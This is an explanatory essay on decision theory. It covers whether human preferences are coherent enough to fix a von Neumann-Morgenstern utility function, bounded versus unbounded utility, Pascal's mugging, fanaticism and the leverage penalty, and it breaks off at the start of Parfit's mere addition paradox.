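# Whether human preferences are consistent enough to fix a utility function, and what conflicting intuitions about aggregation imply for bounded and unbounded utility

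## What a utility function is and what it would take for preferences to fix one

In decision theory, a utility function is a numerical scale for outcomes on which the gamble a person prefers always has the higher expected value. A gamble is any set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so operations and climate policies both count. Not everyone's preferences fit such a scale. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences do if and only if they satisfy a short list of axioms. Preferences that satisfy the axioms of such a theorem are called coherent.

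Whether human preferences are coherent matters a good deal when large numbers are involved. People have views about whether a bigger population is better, how many small benefits outweigh a great one, and what risks are worth running for an enormous good. Many of these views seem to contradict one another. If they do, it is unclear which utility function represents them, or whether any does, and a long dispute over whether utility has an upper limit depends partly on the answer.

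### From rankings to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent these preferences over sure outcomes, so assigning 0, 1 and 2 to Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff works as well as assigning 0, 1 and 1,000. Decision theorists call such numbers ordinal because only their order carries information.

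Ordinal utilities, which only rank outcomes, are not enough to rank gambles. An even chance of two outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of two outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Relabeling the 5 as a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and ranks above the first. For averages to be meaningful, the numbers have to be based on the person's preferences among gambles.

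So offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. If p is close to 1 she takes the ticket, and if it is close to 0 she takes Bangkok. Say she is indifferent at p = 3/4. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and the utility of Bangkok has to be

u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

If she had been indifferent at a one-in-ten chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would be 0.1, hardly better than Amsterdam's. The endpoints of the scale are arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, her actual preferences put Bangkok at 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

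### The axioms and the theorem

That procedure assigns a number to Bangkok, but it does not show that the number will predict her choices in other gambles. For the number to do that, her preferences must meet further conditions, usually stated as four axioms.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. She can compare, for instance, two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many theorists doubt that rationality demands this. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, quotes Robert Aumann's 1962 objection that a person may be unable to reach an honest decision about hypothetical situations she will never face. Comparisons between vast populations are especially hypothetical. Many decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that she could fill any gaps in her preferences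 without breaking the other axioms.

*Transitivity* requires that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C. For example, if she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, she must prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. The standard defence is the money pump. Suppose she will swap Amsterdam for Bangkok and Bangkok for Cardiff, but strictly prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. Then she will pay a little to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, which leaves her where she began but with less money. Larry Temkin has nonetheless argued that transitivity can fail when different features matter in different comparisons, as when speed matters most in comparing one pair of cars and safety in comparing another.

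*Continuity* requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some probability p makes her indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. It implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for £10. Many people reject this when they hear it but, as Stefánsson points out, take the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a £10 note they dropped.

*Independence* means that if a person prefers A to B, she also prefers any gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in A's place. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between the two gambles. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin flip for tea or nothing to a coin flip for coffee or nothing.

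Independence is the axiom people most famously violate. In a version of Maurice Allais's example from 1953, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise, and many of the same people choose the chance of $2,500. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. No assignment of utilities to the dollar amounts can satisfy both. One reply is to redescribe the outcomes, so that ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 counts as nothing plus disappointment. This removes the inconsistency, but it makes the outcomes depend on which options were available.

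Another assumption, easy to miss, is that only the final probabilities matter. A prize for tossing three heads in a row must be worth exactly as much as the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball out of eight, even to a person who enjoys tossing coins.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences over all the gambles one can build from a finite set of outcomes satisfy the axioms if and only if some function u on outcomes represents them. This means that she weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility, the sum of p × u over its possible outcomes, is at least as high. If u represents her preferences, the functions that do so are exactly those of the form au + b, where a and b are constants and a is positive. Ratios of differences are the same on all of them, so if the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on one scale,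 it is three times as large on every other. The zero point has no significance, and neither do comparisons between one person's numbers and another's.

To say that preferences fix a utility function is to say that they fix it this far.

### Utility is not welfare

Welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it, does not appear in the theorem. Utility and welfare are easy to confuse because economists use the word "utility" for both, a habit that John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames for serious mistakes in economics and philosophy. Suppose utility did measure welfare, so that u = aw + b where w is the person's welfare. Then one unit of welfare for certain would be exactly as good for her as an even chance of two units or none. Broome calls this assumption Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 paper, and finds it implausible on its face, since the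 safe option may well be better. Expected utility theory does not need the hypothesis, because it allows utility to rise ever more slowly as welfare increases, in which case risk to welfare is bad.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility scale is convenient for describing a person's behaviour under risk but has no further ethical significance. If we square the scale, which keeps the order for positive values, we can describe the same person, making the same choices, as maximising the expected square root of the new quantity.

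This matters for large populations because of the total view, on which one population is better than another exactly when its sum of welfare is greater. That sum has no ceiling. Anyone who takes utility to be the sum of welfare will conclude straight away that utility is unbounded, and it will look as if the only way to deny it is to stop caring about additional people. But the total view is a ranking of sure outcomes, and many scales preserve that ranking. Let N be the number of equally good lives, in billions, and let

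u = N / (N + 1).

One billion lives have a utility of 0.5, three billion 0.75 and nine billion 0.9, and no population reaches 1. More lives are always better, as on the total view, but two people who agree on that ranking of sure outcomes could still disagree about gambles. On this scale, a billion lives for certain are better than an even chance of either any given population or no one, because half of a number below 1 is less than 0.5. If utility is simply N, the number of lives, an even chance of either more than two billion lives or no one is better than the certain billion.

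Not everyone accepts so sharp a separation. John Harsanyi proved that if the overall ranking of gambles and each individual's ranking all obey the expected-utility axioms, and the overall ranking respects unanimous individual judgements, then overall good is a sum of individual utilities. He took this to establish utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of welfare. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so he was free to give it one. If she is right, Broome's complaint is weaker. But utility could still be bounded, because Harsanyi measures the size of a welfare difference by attitudes to gambles, and those attitudes could yield a bounded or an unbounded scale.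 His theorem also assumes a fixed population, so it does not settle what happens to the total as people are added.

### Bounded and unbounded utility

Since the disagreement is about gambles, one can define boundedness without mentioning numbers. A person's utility is unbounded above when, for any A that she prefers to B and any probability p above zero, there is some outcome C such that she prefers B with a chance p of getting C instead to having A. In symbols, she needs a C for which

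(1 − p) × u(B) + p × u(C) > u(A), or equivalently u(C) > u(B) + (u(A) − u(B)) / p.

If u has no upper limit, such a C exists however small p is. If u has an upper limit, the right-hand side exceeds it when p is small enough, so no such C exists. Reversing the signs gives the definition of utility that is unbounded below. In that case, however small the chance of a disaster, a fixed sacrifice is worth making to avoid it if the disaster is bad enough.

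Let A be three billion lives and B one billion, and compare getting A for certain with a gamble that gives C with some probability and B otherwise. If u = N, where N is the number of lives in billions, a one-in-a-million chance of C makes the gamble better once C contains slightly more than two million billion lives. If u = N / (N + 1), no C makes the gamble better unless its probability is above one half. A bounded function that levels off more slowly would have a far lower threshold, but for every pair A and B, every bounded function has a probability below which no C is good enough. With unbounded utility, a tiny probability of a sufficiently greater good beats any sure good, a pattern called fanaticism.

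A finite list of outcomes has a best and a worst member, so whether utility is bounded only becomes an interesting question when there is no best outcome. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms extend to that case for gambles with finitely many possible results, and they permit both bounded and unbounded utility functions. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, which also cover gambles with infinitely many results, permit only bounded ones. Within von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, then, any bound must come from the person's own preferences.

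Ordinary preferences can imply that a utility function is bounded. Stefánsson reports a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about a person who, however rich she is, turns down an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100. If she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount, no matter how large. Refusing the small bet at every level of wealth implies that an extra dollar is worth slightly less to her each time she gets a little richer. These reductions compound, so her utility for money stays below a fixed limit. Rabin thought it absurd to refuse the larger bet, and concluded that expected utility theory is the wrong explanation of people's caution over small sums. Whether or not he is right, it is risky to infer a bound from a few familiar choices, because the person making them may not have a utility function.

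### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging made the choice between bounded and unbounded utility pressing, after a long time when it could seem a technicality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posed the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* preserves his wording, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The mugger's number, which has four arrows, is larger still.

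Yudkowsky's point was that the story's probability falls much more slowly than the number of victims can grow, so its improbability is not enough reason to dismiss it. The usual formal versions of Occam's razor assign a hypothesis a prior probability based on the length of the shortest program that expresses it, regardless of the program's running time or memory use. A few extra symbols make the number of victims incomparably larger but lower the probability only modestly. If disutility grows in proportion to the number of victims, the expected loss from refusing far exceeds five dollars. Yudkowsky was sure that he did not want to reason this way, but he had no satisfactory resolution and invited his readers to look for one.

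Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* recasts the problem as a dialogue in which a mugger offers Blaise Pascal a reward for his wallet. The mugger insists that his powers are finite, so the problem can't be attributed to paradoxes of infinity. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* reproduces the calculation. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days for the one Pascal gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

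The arithmetic counts each happy day as one unit of utility, however many Pascal already has. The theorem does not justify this step from welfare to utility. If Pascal's utility is bounded, there is a limit to what any promise can be worth to him, so below some probability of delivery, no promise is worth his wallet. In Yudkowsky's version the mugger makes a threat, so the lower bound matters instead. A bound does not guarantee that Pascal will refuse, however. If the distance from his present utility to the upper bound is a trillion times the value of his wallet, a mugger with a one-in-a-billion chance of delivering can still get the wallet by promising enough. And someone who holds that the utility function is "not up for grabs" will object that if a person's preferences have already fixed an unbounded function, escaping muggers is no reason to adopt a bounded one.

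### How preferences can fail to fix a function

A person's preferences may not yet fix a utility function, and they can fall short in several ways. They may contradict the axioms, as those of Allais's subjects do, and then no utility function represents them as they stand. The person then has to change some of the preferences, redescribe the outcomes, or do without a utility function.

Preferences may instead be incomplete. Someone may have no view on whether ten billion excellent lives are better than a trillion mediocre ones, and this gap need not conflict with anything else she thinks. Every consistent way of filling it then gives a complete set of preferences with its own utility function, and her current preferences don't determine which one to choose.

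Or her preferences may fit several functions equally well. With population N again measured in billions, one function might be u = N, and another might equal N up to ten billion and 20 − 100/N above that, levelling off below 20. The two agree on every gamble whose outcomes all contain ten billion people or fewer, so a person could have firm, coherent preferences about all of those gambles without showing whether her utility is bounded. She may have definite preferences about larger populations that have never come up, in which case the function is there to discover. If she has none, her preferences are again incomplete, and the missing ones concern exactly the gambles that distinguish bounded from unbounded utility.

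## The view that considered preferences fix an unbounded utility function

Some philosophers and writers think that people's preferences, or at least those that survive careful reflection, already determine a utility function with no upper limit. If they are right, the trouble that large numbers cause for decision theory is no reason to adopt a bounded function. The function describes what a person wants, and she can't want something else just because it would be more convenient.

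### The principle and Yudkowsky's evidence for it

Yudkowsky stated the principle in response to the philosopher Vann McGee, who had argued that anyone with an unbounded utility function will accept an infinite series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky replied that "the utility function is not up for grabs." He objected to being told that he must follow a certain decision procedure, and then that he must change his morality because the procedure would otherwise make him lose. He thought one should instead drop a procedure that loses.

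Yudkowsky compared McGee's advice to a bad way of dealing with Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that you would not take a second box, which holds $1,000. Causal decision theory, the dominant theory among philosophers, recommends taking both boxes, and people who follow it usually leave with $1,000. They could make this count as a success by deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000. Yudkowsky considers adopting a bound to escape McGee's bets the same kind of mistake.

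According to LessWrong's *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, the principle has exceptions, because rationality can correct people who have misjudged what they want or whose wants are "just plain inconsistent". On its discussion page, *Talk:The utility function is not up for grabs*, Vladimir Nesov compares a utility function to a prior, the probabilities a reasoner starts with before seeing any evidence. He regards both as part of the problem statement, so a decision theorist has to work with them as they are.

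Yudkowsky doesn't extend this protection to every gut reaction. He thinks people recoil from the Repugnant Conclusion (the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones) mostly because they fail to multiply. He also believes that moral arguments can and should change people's minds. This is consistent with a fixed utility function if arguments help people discover their values, just as mathematicians learn about prime numbers without altering them. But that account assumes that people have definite values to discover. The principle protects a utility function that a person already has, whether bounded or unbounded, and isn't evidence that she has one.

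Yudkowsky's evidence about himself is a preference about how long to live. He wrote that there is no finite number of years N for which he would prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years (10 to the power of 10^100). Write G for a googolplex. The second gamble is at least as good as the first when

0.8 × (u(forever) − u(N)) ≥ 0.000001 × (u(N) − u(G)).

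Suppose his utility is bounded, longer lives are always better, and the utility of living forever is the limit that the utility of finite lives approaches as they get longer. As N grows, the left side shrinks to zero but the right side does not, so for some N he would have to prefer the first gamble. He never would, so his utility is unbounded.

He said this preference was enough to show that his utility is unbounded, but it isn't quite, because immortality might be worth more than that limit. If the utility of finite lives starts at 0 and approaches 0.9, and living forever is worth 1, the left side is always at least 0.08 and the right side never exceeds a millionth, so a bounded function fits his preference. Replacing "forever" with a finite number of years M, which may depend on N, repairs the argument. If for every N some M makes the second gamble better, utility has to be unbounded,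 whatever immortality is worth.

### A sum over lives

Not everyone wants to live that long, so the case for unbounded utility can't depend on Yudkowsky's tastes. A more general argument starts from the idea that saving a child here matters just as much whether or not there are people on a distant planet who will never interact with us. If the value of each life doesn't depend on how many others exist elsewhere (a property philosophers call separability), the value of a population is the sum of the values of its members' lives, and that sum grows without limit as people are added.

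A ranking of sure outcomes can be a sum even though utility levels off, as it does on the scale N / (N + 1). For the argument to reach utility, separability has to apply to gambles too. Suppose that populations with more total welfare are always better. Suppose also that when a choice affects only people here, the amount of welfare elsewhere never changes which gamble is better. Let w be the total welfare here and m a fixed amount of welfare elsewhere. Then u(m + w) and u(w) represent the same preferences over gambles on w, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that

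u(m + w) = a × u(w) + b,

where a is positive and both a and b may depend on m. Apart from the choice of units and zero point, only three kinds of continuous increasing function satisfy this for every m: u = w, u = 1 − r^(−w), and u = r^w − 1, where r is any number above 1.

The function 1 − r^(−w) never rises above 1, so separability alone does not rule out an upper bound. But if r is 2, a world with a total welfare of −10 has a utility of −1,023, and utility falls without limit as total welfare decreases further. If total welfare can be arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low, all three functions are therefore unbounded in at least one direction, so a person who is willing to ignore unaffected strangers in every gamble cannot have a utility function that is bounded both above and below.

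The plain sum, u = w, requires one more assumption: the value of one planet's flourishing does not depend on what happens to another. Suppose a coin decides the fate of two planets. In one gamble, both flourish on heads and neither does on tails. In the other, the coin decides which of the two flourishes. Each planet has an even chance of flourishing in either gamble, so under this assumption the gambles are equally good. Anyone who prefers to be sure of one flourishing planet does not value lives as a plain sum, although her utility may still be unbounded.

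Alex Mennen, a critic on LessWrong, doubts that there is much of an argument here. In *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, he complains that the claim about distant events mostly restates the linear utility hypothesis, his name for the plain sum, in a more appealing form. Defenders have told him that people value their experiences for what they are like, and that an altruist should value them for the same reason. Mennen replies with a case in which Alice and Bob are both in danger and you can save only one. You learn that someone has just made a copy of Alice, and that the copy is on her way to live out her life on a distant planet. Mennen counts this as a reason to save Bob, because your choice determines whether Bob lives at all, but only whether Alice has one life or two. He adds that distant people may have wishes about the rest of the universe that deserve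 respect, as the wishes of dead friends do.

These cases count against separability but give little support to a bound. Someone could give no weight to duplicates and still count every different person in full. Her utility would then be bounded only if the number of possible different lives is limited.

### Why small choices look linear

Some people defend linear utility by pointing out how little anyone can affect. A donor or a government changes the lives of a small fraction of the billions of people on Earth, and there may be vastly more people in the rest of the universe. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. So whatever the overall shape of the utility function, saving 10,000 people should be worth about ten times as much as saving 1,000, and someone should be willing to pay about ten times as much to save 20,000 birds as to save 2,000. A sudden jump or bend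 in the function would hardly matter in practice, because nobody knows the state of the universe well enough to tell whether a particular rescue would cross it.

This is a good argument about ordinary charity, but it doesn't show that utility is linear everywhere. The function u = N / (N + 1), where N is again the number of equally good lives in billions, is almost perfectly linear over thousands of lives but far from linear over tens of billions. If there are already eight billion people, adding 10,000 more is worth 9.99999 times as much as adding 1,000, while adding 80 billion is worth only 1.9 times as much as adding eight billion.

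Bounded and unbounded utility functions lead to different choices only when the stakes are not small compared with everything else. Pascal's mugger, for example, claims to control more lives than anyone had reason to believe existed. A defender of linear utility could reply that the universe may be larger still, so that these lives are a small part of it, but the mugger can always name a bigger number. Ordinary altruistic behaviour, where the stakes are relatively small, is therefore weak evidence for either view. A person who donates as if every life counted equally could have an unbounded utility function, or a bounded one that is nearly linear over the range she can affect.

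### Trading a little probability for a lot more value

The most direct argument from ordinary judgements to unbounded utility proceeds in small steps. Suppose you are certain to save one life, but can swap this for a 99% chance of saving ten lives and a 1% chance of saving no one. That seems a good trade. You can then keep swapping, each time multiplying the number of lives by 10 and the probability of saving them by 0.99, which multiplies the expected number of lives saved by 9.9.

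After 1,000 swaps the probability has fallen to 0.99^1000, which is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. You will almost certainly save no one, but if you succeed, you save 10^1000 people. If every gamble in the series is better than the one before it, transitivity implies that this long shot is better than saving one life for certain. A person who doesn't want to accept that has to refuse one of the swaps or give up transitivity. If the series continues, the probability is below one in ten billion by 2,300 swaps, and it eventually falls below any positive number.

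Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024) that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A *timid* theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Neither recklessness nor timidity is attractive in daily life. Tomi Francis notes in a *Summary* of the paper that it would be unreasonably timid to go without toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

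For someone who maximises expected utility, a swap is worth making when the tenfold increase in lives raises utility by more than about 1%. Bounded utility can't rise by that much with every tenfold increase. Suppose utility follows the scale N / (N + 1) and she starts with a billion lives for certain. The first swap, to a 99% chance of ten billion, is an improvement, and so is the second, to a 98% chance of 100 billion. But 100 billion lives have a utility of 0.990, and a 99% chance of a trillion has an expected utility of 0.989, so the third swap isn't worth making. Replacing the trillion with a larger population doesn't help, because utility never exceeds 1 and 99% of 1 is less than 0.9901. On this scale, someone who has 100 billion lives for certain should turn down a 1% risk of losing them all, no matter how many lives she could gain.

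Someone with a suitable bounded utility function can accept all 1,000 swaps if the function's upper limit is more than 23,000 times as far above zero as the utility of the first life. Accepting the long shot at the end of a finite series therefore doesn't prove that a person's utility is unbounded. That would follow only if she would accept such trades at every scale, including ones she has never thought about.

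Defenders of unbounded utility think she should. If a 1% risk is worth taking to turn one life into ten, or a billion into ten billion, it is hard to find a number of lives at which it stops being worth taking. Giving up transitivity exposes a person to money pumps. Defenders grant that accepting the long shot may be odd, but they think the alternatives are at least as odd.

Hayden Wilkinson makes this case at length in *In defence of fanaticism* (2020). His main example, Dyson's Wager, appears in *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*. You can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium could run human minds living blissful lives indefinitely. There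 is a tiny chance that your $2,000 would determine whether this happens.

Most people would buy the bednets. Wilkinson argues that a general policy of making such choices has severe drawbacks. It requires declining attractive trade-offs, as someone does by refusing a swap in the series above. It also requires either ranking structurally identical pairs of gambles inconsistently or being absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Other drawbacks involve unaffected people in distant places and times. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2021) examines these alongside a related argument from Beckstead and Thomas. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is highly plausible by comparison.

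Christian Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality. They conflict with acyclicity (preferences never run in a circle), a minimal dominance principle (roughly, a gamble that is sure to turn out better is better), and the principle that any outcome could be better or worse. For example, suppose the utility of N lives is N / (N + 1). At a million billion lives, utility is so close to 1 that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction outweighs any gain. A person with this function ignores tiny chances of enormous goods, but once things are good enough, a tiny chance of disaster determines her choices.

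Recklessness is still hard to accept, and Beckstead and Thomas describe all three options as unpalatable. Yudkowsky had trouble with a version of the problem based on an argument by Wei Dai. You have an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within an hour. A being called Omega offers you a series of trades, charging a penny for the first. Each trade replaces a lifespan of L years with one of 10^L years but multiplies your chance of getting it by 0.999999. Even someone whose utility grows only with the logarithm of lifespan would gladly accept each trade. After about 2.3 billion trades, your chance of surviving the hour is 1 in 10^1000. Omega then offers to sell you back your original gamble for another penny, and you pay. Yudkowsky thought the Repugnant Conclusion had an obvious answer, but he admitted that this dilemma confused him and that his responses grew stranger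 the more he examined them. That admission is awkward for him because he takes his unbounded utility function to be a fixed fact about what he wants.

### Paying the mugger or disbelieving him

Someone with an unbounded utility function still needs an answer to Pascal's mugger. The simplest answer is to accept the reasoning. On this view, it could sometimes be right to give five dollars to a stranger with an incredible story, and the sense that this is absurd is another gut reaction to overrule.

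Accepting fanaticism doesn't commit anyone to paying this mugger. Spending the five dollars on something else also has some tiny chance of affecting enormous numbers of people, perhaps a better chance than paying him does. The mugger might also be more likely to harm people if you pay. But a defender of fanaticism who relies on these considerations has to claim that they do in fact outweigh the case for paying, and she would still have to pay if tiny probabilities favoured it.

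The other reply is that the mugger's story is far less probable than it first seems. Yudkowsky considered a rule called the leverage penalty. If only one person among n can decide the fate of all the rest, a person picked at random has a 1 in n chance of being that person. So if a stranger tells you that you are that person, the rule divides the probability of his story by n.

The penalty exactly cancels the size of the threat. Say that, before applying it, you give the mugger a one-in-a-billion chance of telling the truth. After the penalty the chance is one in a billion divided by n, and the expected number of lives you save by paying is

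n × (10^(−9) / n) = 10^(−9),

whatever n is. At the price in Wilkinson's example, five dollars' worth of bednets saves 1/400 of a life in expectation. You can value every life equally, keep an unbounded utility function, and send the mugger away.

Some people instead defend tiny probabilities by arguing that the probabilities of all hypotheses must add up to 1, but this doesn't show that the mugger's story has a tiny probability. The mugger could name infinitely many numbers of victims, so most of those numbers must have very low probabilities, but the ones people can describe in a sentence need not. You can give half the total probability to the simplest hypothesis, a quarter to the next, and so on, and a number like 3^^^3 (the tower of exponents described earlier) comes fairly early in that order because its description is short. If there is a good reason to penalise the mugger's story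 in proportion to n, it must be that the story puts you in an unusual position.

### Mennen's objections to the penalty

Mennen's first objection was that the penalty doesn't explain why people refuse. Suppose the mugger claims to control 3^^^3 lives and then tears a hole in the sky. The chance that the display is a trick or a hallucination is at least about 1 in 10^(10^26), a figure Mennen takes from Yudkowsky. The penalty is a factor of 1 in 3^^^3, which is incomparably smaller, so someone who applies it consistently will remain certain that the mugger is lying, however spectacular the evidence.

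People would not react like this. Suppose the mugger adds that if his story is true, so is some unrelated and fairly unlikely claim, and you later get a chance to bet on that claim. After watching the sky open, you might well treat his remark as evidence for the claim and take the bet at good enough odds. If you gave his story a probability near 1/3^^^3, his remark would give you no reason to bet.

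Yudkowsky suggested that a person might drop the penalty once the sky opened, because human reasoners can't work out the implications of all possible evidence in advance. A mathematician who hasn't thought of a proof may give a theorem a 50% chance, and raise it to 90% when someone mentions a lemma that makes the proof easy. Mennen replied that in the mugger's case the thought experiment has already supplied the implication. Suppose you agree that after seeing the sky open you would give the story a 1 in 1,000 chance, and that the chance of your seeing such a thing is 10^(−12). Then the probability you should give the story now is at least

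1/1,000 × 10^(−12) = 10^(−15).

Multiply that by 3^^^3 lives and the penalty has done nothing to stop the mugger.

This seems right. Anyone who wants to keep the penalty has to keep it even after the sky opens. She could still pay at that point, because the evidence would multiply the expected number of lives saved by an enormous factor, but she would be almost certain that paying did no good. Yudkowsky admitted that this made him nervous, and Mennen took his discomfort with paying for so small a chance as a sign that his utility is really bounded. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an expression of unease. A defender who already overrules many of her reactions to large numbers could overrule this one.

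Mennen also argued that the penalty is wrong even for an ideal reasoner. He recommended choosing a policy before learning which person you are, instead of asking how likely you are to be in a special position. Suppose there are 3^^^3 copies of you, and a being with the mugger's powers approaches one of them. It offers no evidence, and it kills all the others if that copy refuses to pay. All the copies follow the same policy, so it doesn't matter which one the being approaches, and the leverage penalty doesn't apply. This scenario is very improbable, but its probability is greater than 1 in 3^^^3. If every life counts equally, a policy of paying seems far better than a policy of refusing.

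A commenter pointed out that this leaves out another possible world with 3^^^3 copies of you, in which no one has such powers but ordinary impostors approach some of the copies and tell the same story. If impostors reach one copy in ten billion, a policy of paying costs five dollars to each of 3^^^3 × 10^(−10) copies. The factor of 3^^^3 is now on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the decision depends on how likely a genuine mugger is compared with impostors. If we value a life at $10 million, paying is worthwhile only if the world with the genuine mugger is at least 5 × 10^(−17) times as likely as the world with the impostors. Since impostors are so much more plausible, you should probably refuse. But if the mugger tears open the sky, you should perhaps pay, because very few impostors can do that.

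Mennen accepted the correction, which is better for the defender than the original penalty because it gives a sensible answer both before and after the evidence. But Mennen argues in *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* that the answer keeps changing as more possible worlds are added to the calculation. A world could contain (3^^^3)^2 copies of you, of whom 3^^^3 meet genuine muggers, each controlling 3^^^3 lives. Adding that world again favours paying. Adding a world of the same size with only impostors favours refusing, and adding a world with (3^^^3)^3 copies and more genuine muggers favours paying. Mennen compares the result to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., which does not converge. Grouping the terms in pairs gives 0, but leaving the first term alone and pairing the rest gives 1.

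The leverage penalty fails here because it concerns how much influence one person has, and the problem here is how many people there might be. If a world of 2^k people has probability 2^(−k) for every k from 1 upwards, each size of world adds one person to the expected population, and the total is infinite. To avoid this, the probability of a world would have to fall faster than its population grows. The argument for the penalty doesn't support that assumption, so a defender would need a separate reason to think that large worlds are improbable simply because they are large.

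The same difficulty affects those who would pay. Mennen once wrote as if linear utility clearly favoured paying, but he came to think this was a mistake, because the answer depends on which possible worlds one chooses to include. If the expected utilities of paying and refusing don't converge, neither is higher.

Mennen describes a way to keep a sum over lives and still get definite answers, which is to weight each experience so that the weights across the whole universe add up to a finite total. If there is also a limit to how good a single experience can be, every expected utility converges. But utility is then bounded, and the separability argument was meant to show that it is unbounded. Mennen also sees no reason to care more about an experience in one part of the universe than about the same experience in another, unless the weights correspond to something physically real.

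Yudkowsky's principle suggests instead that a person with unbounded values should keep them when expected utility gives no answer, and look for another way to make decisions. She could do that and still care about each additional life as much as the last. But her scale of value would no longer be a utility function for all the gambles she faces, because for some of them its expected value would not determine what she prefers.

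## The view that aggregation intuitions conflict, so no single utility function has to be preserved

Yudkowsky told people not to replace the utility function they have. One reply, raised in online discussion of Pascal's mugging in 2010, is that many people don't have a utility function. Their intuitions about adding up welfare contradict each other, most obviously when the number of people varies, and no function can represent contradictory preferences. If so, they give up nothing by adopting a bounded utility function.

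### The argument and its two conclusions

Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. A utility function represents a person's preferences only if they are coherent.
2. Many people's preferences about how benefits to different people add up are not coherent.
3. So no utility function represents all of these people's preferences.
4. The principle that the utility function is not up for grabs protects only a function that already represents a person's preferences.
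5. So the principle doesn't stop these people from adopting a bounded utility function.

The first step follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Defenders of the principle more or less concede the fourth step, since they already make an exception for plainly inconsistent wants. Most of the dispute is therefore about the second step.

Step 5 removes one objection to bounded utility but gives no reason to prefer it, and the same steps would let a person adopt an unbounded function. People who make the argument usually want the stronger conclusion that a bounded function is the one to adopt, so they add that bounded functions come closer to what people care about. Human emotional responses can't keep growing in proportion to the numbers involved. If utility grows without limit as happy lives are added, enough of those lives will outweigh everything that isn't a matter of quantity,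 such as the existence of at least some art and knowledge, or the proportion of lives that are very good rather than barely worth living. A bounded function can give each of these a share of the available range, and can even reserve a share for infinite quantities of something good. A person whose utility has a high bound wouldn't have to pay the mugger either, because there are more credible ways to pursue an enormous payoff, such as investing in civilisation in case physics turns out to allow unlimited computation. The contradictions in people's intuitions don't establish any of this, so the stronger conclusion needs its own defence.

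Even for the modest conclusion, the argument works best against people whose only reason for unbounded utility is that the value of lives adds up. A person whose views about populations contradict each other may still have coherent preferences about how long to live. If those preferences require unbounded utility, as Yudkowsky said his do, any utility function that respects them is unbounded, whatever the person decides about populations.

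### The mere addition paradox

The best-known evidence for the second step is the mere addition paradox, from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. It compares three populations. In A, 1,000 people each have a welfare of 100. In A+, the same people are just as well off, and another 1,000 people each have a welfare of 40. In B, 2,000 people each have a welfare of 80.

| Population | Who exists | Average welfare | Total welfare |
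|---|---|---|---|
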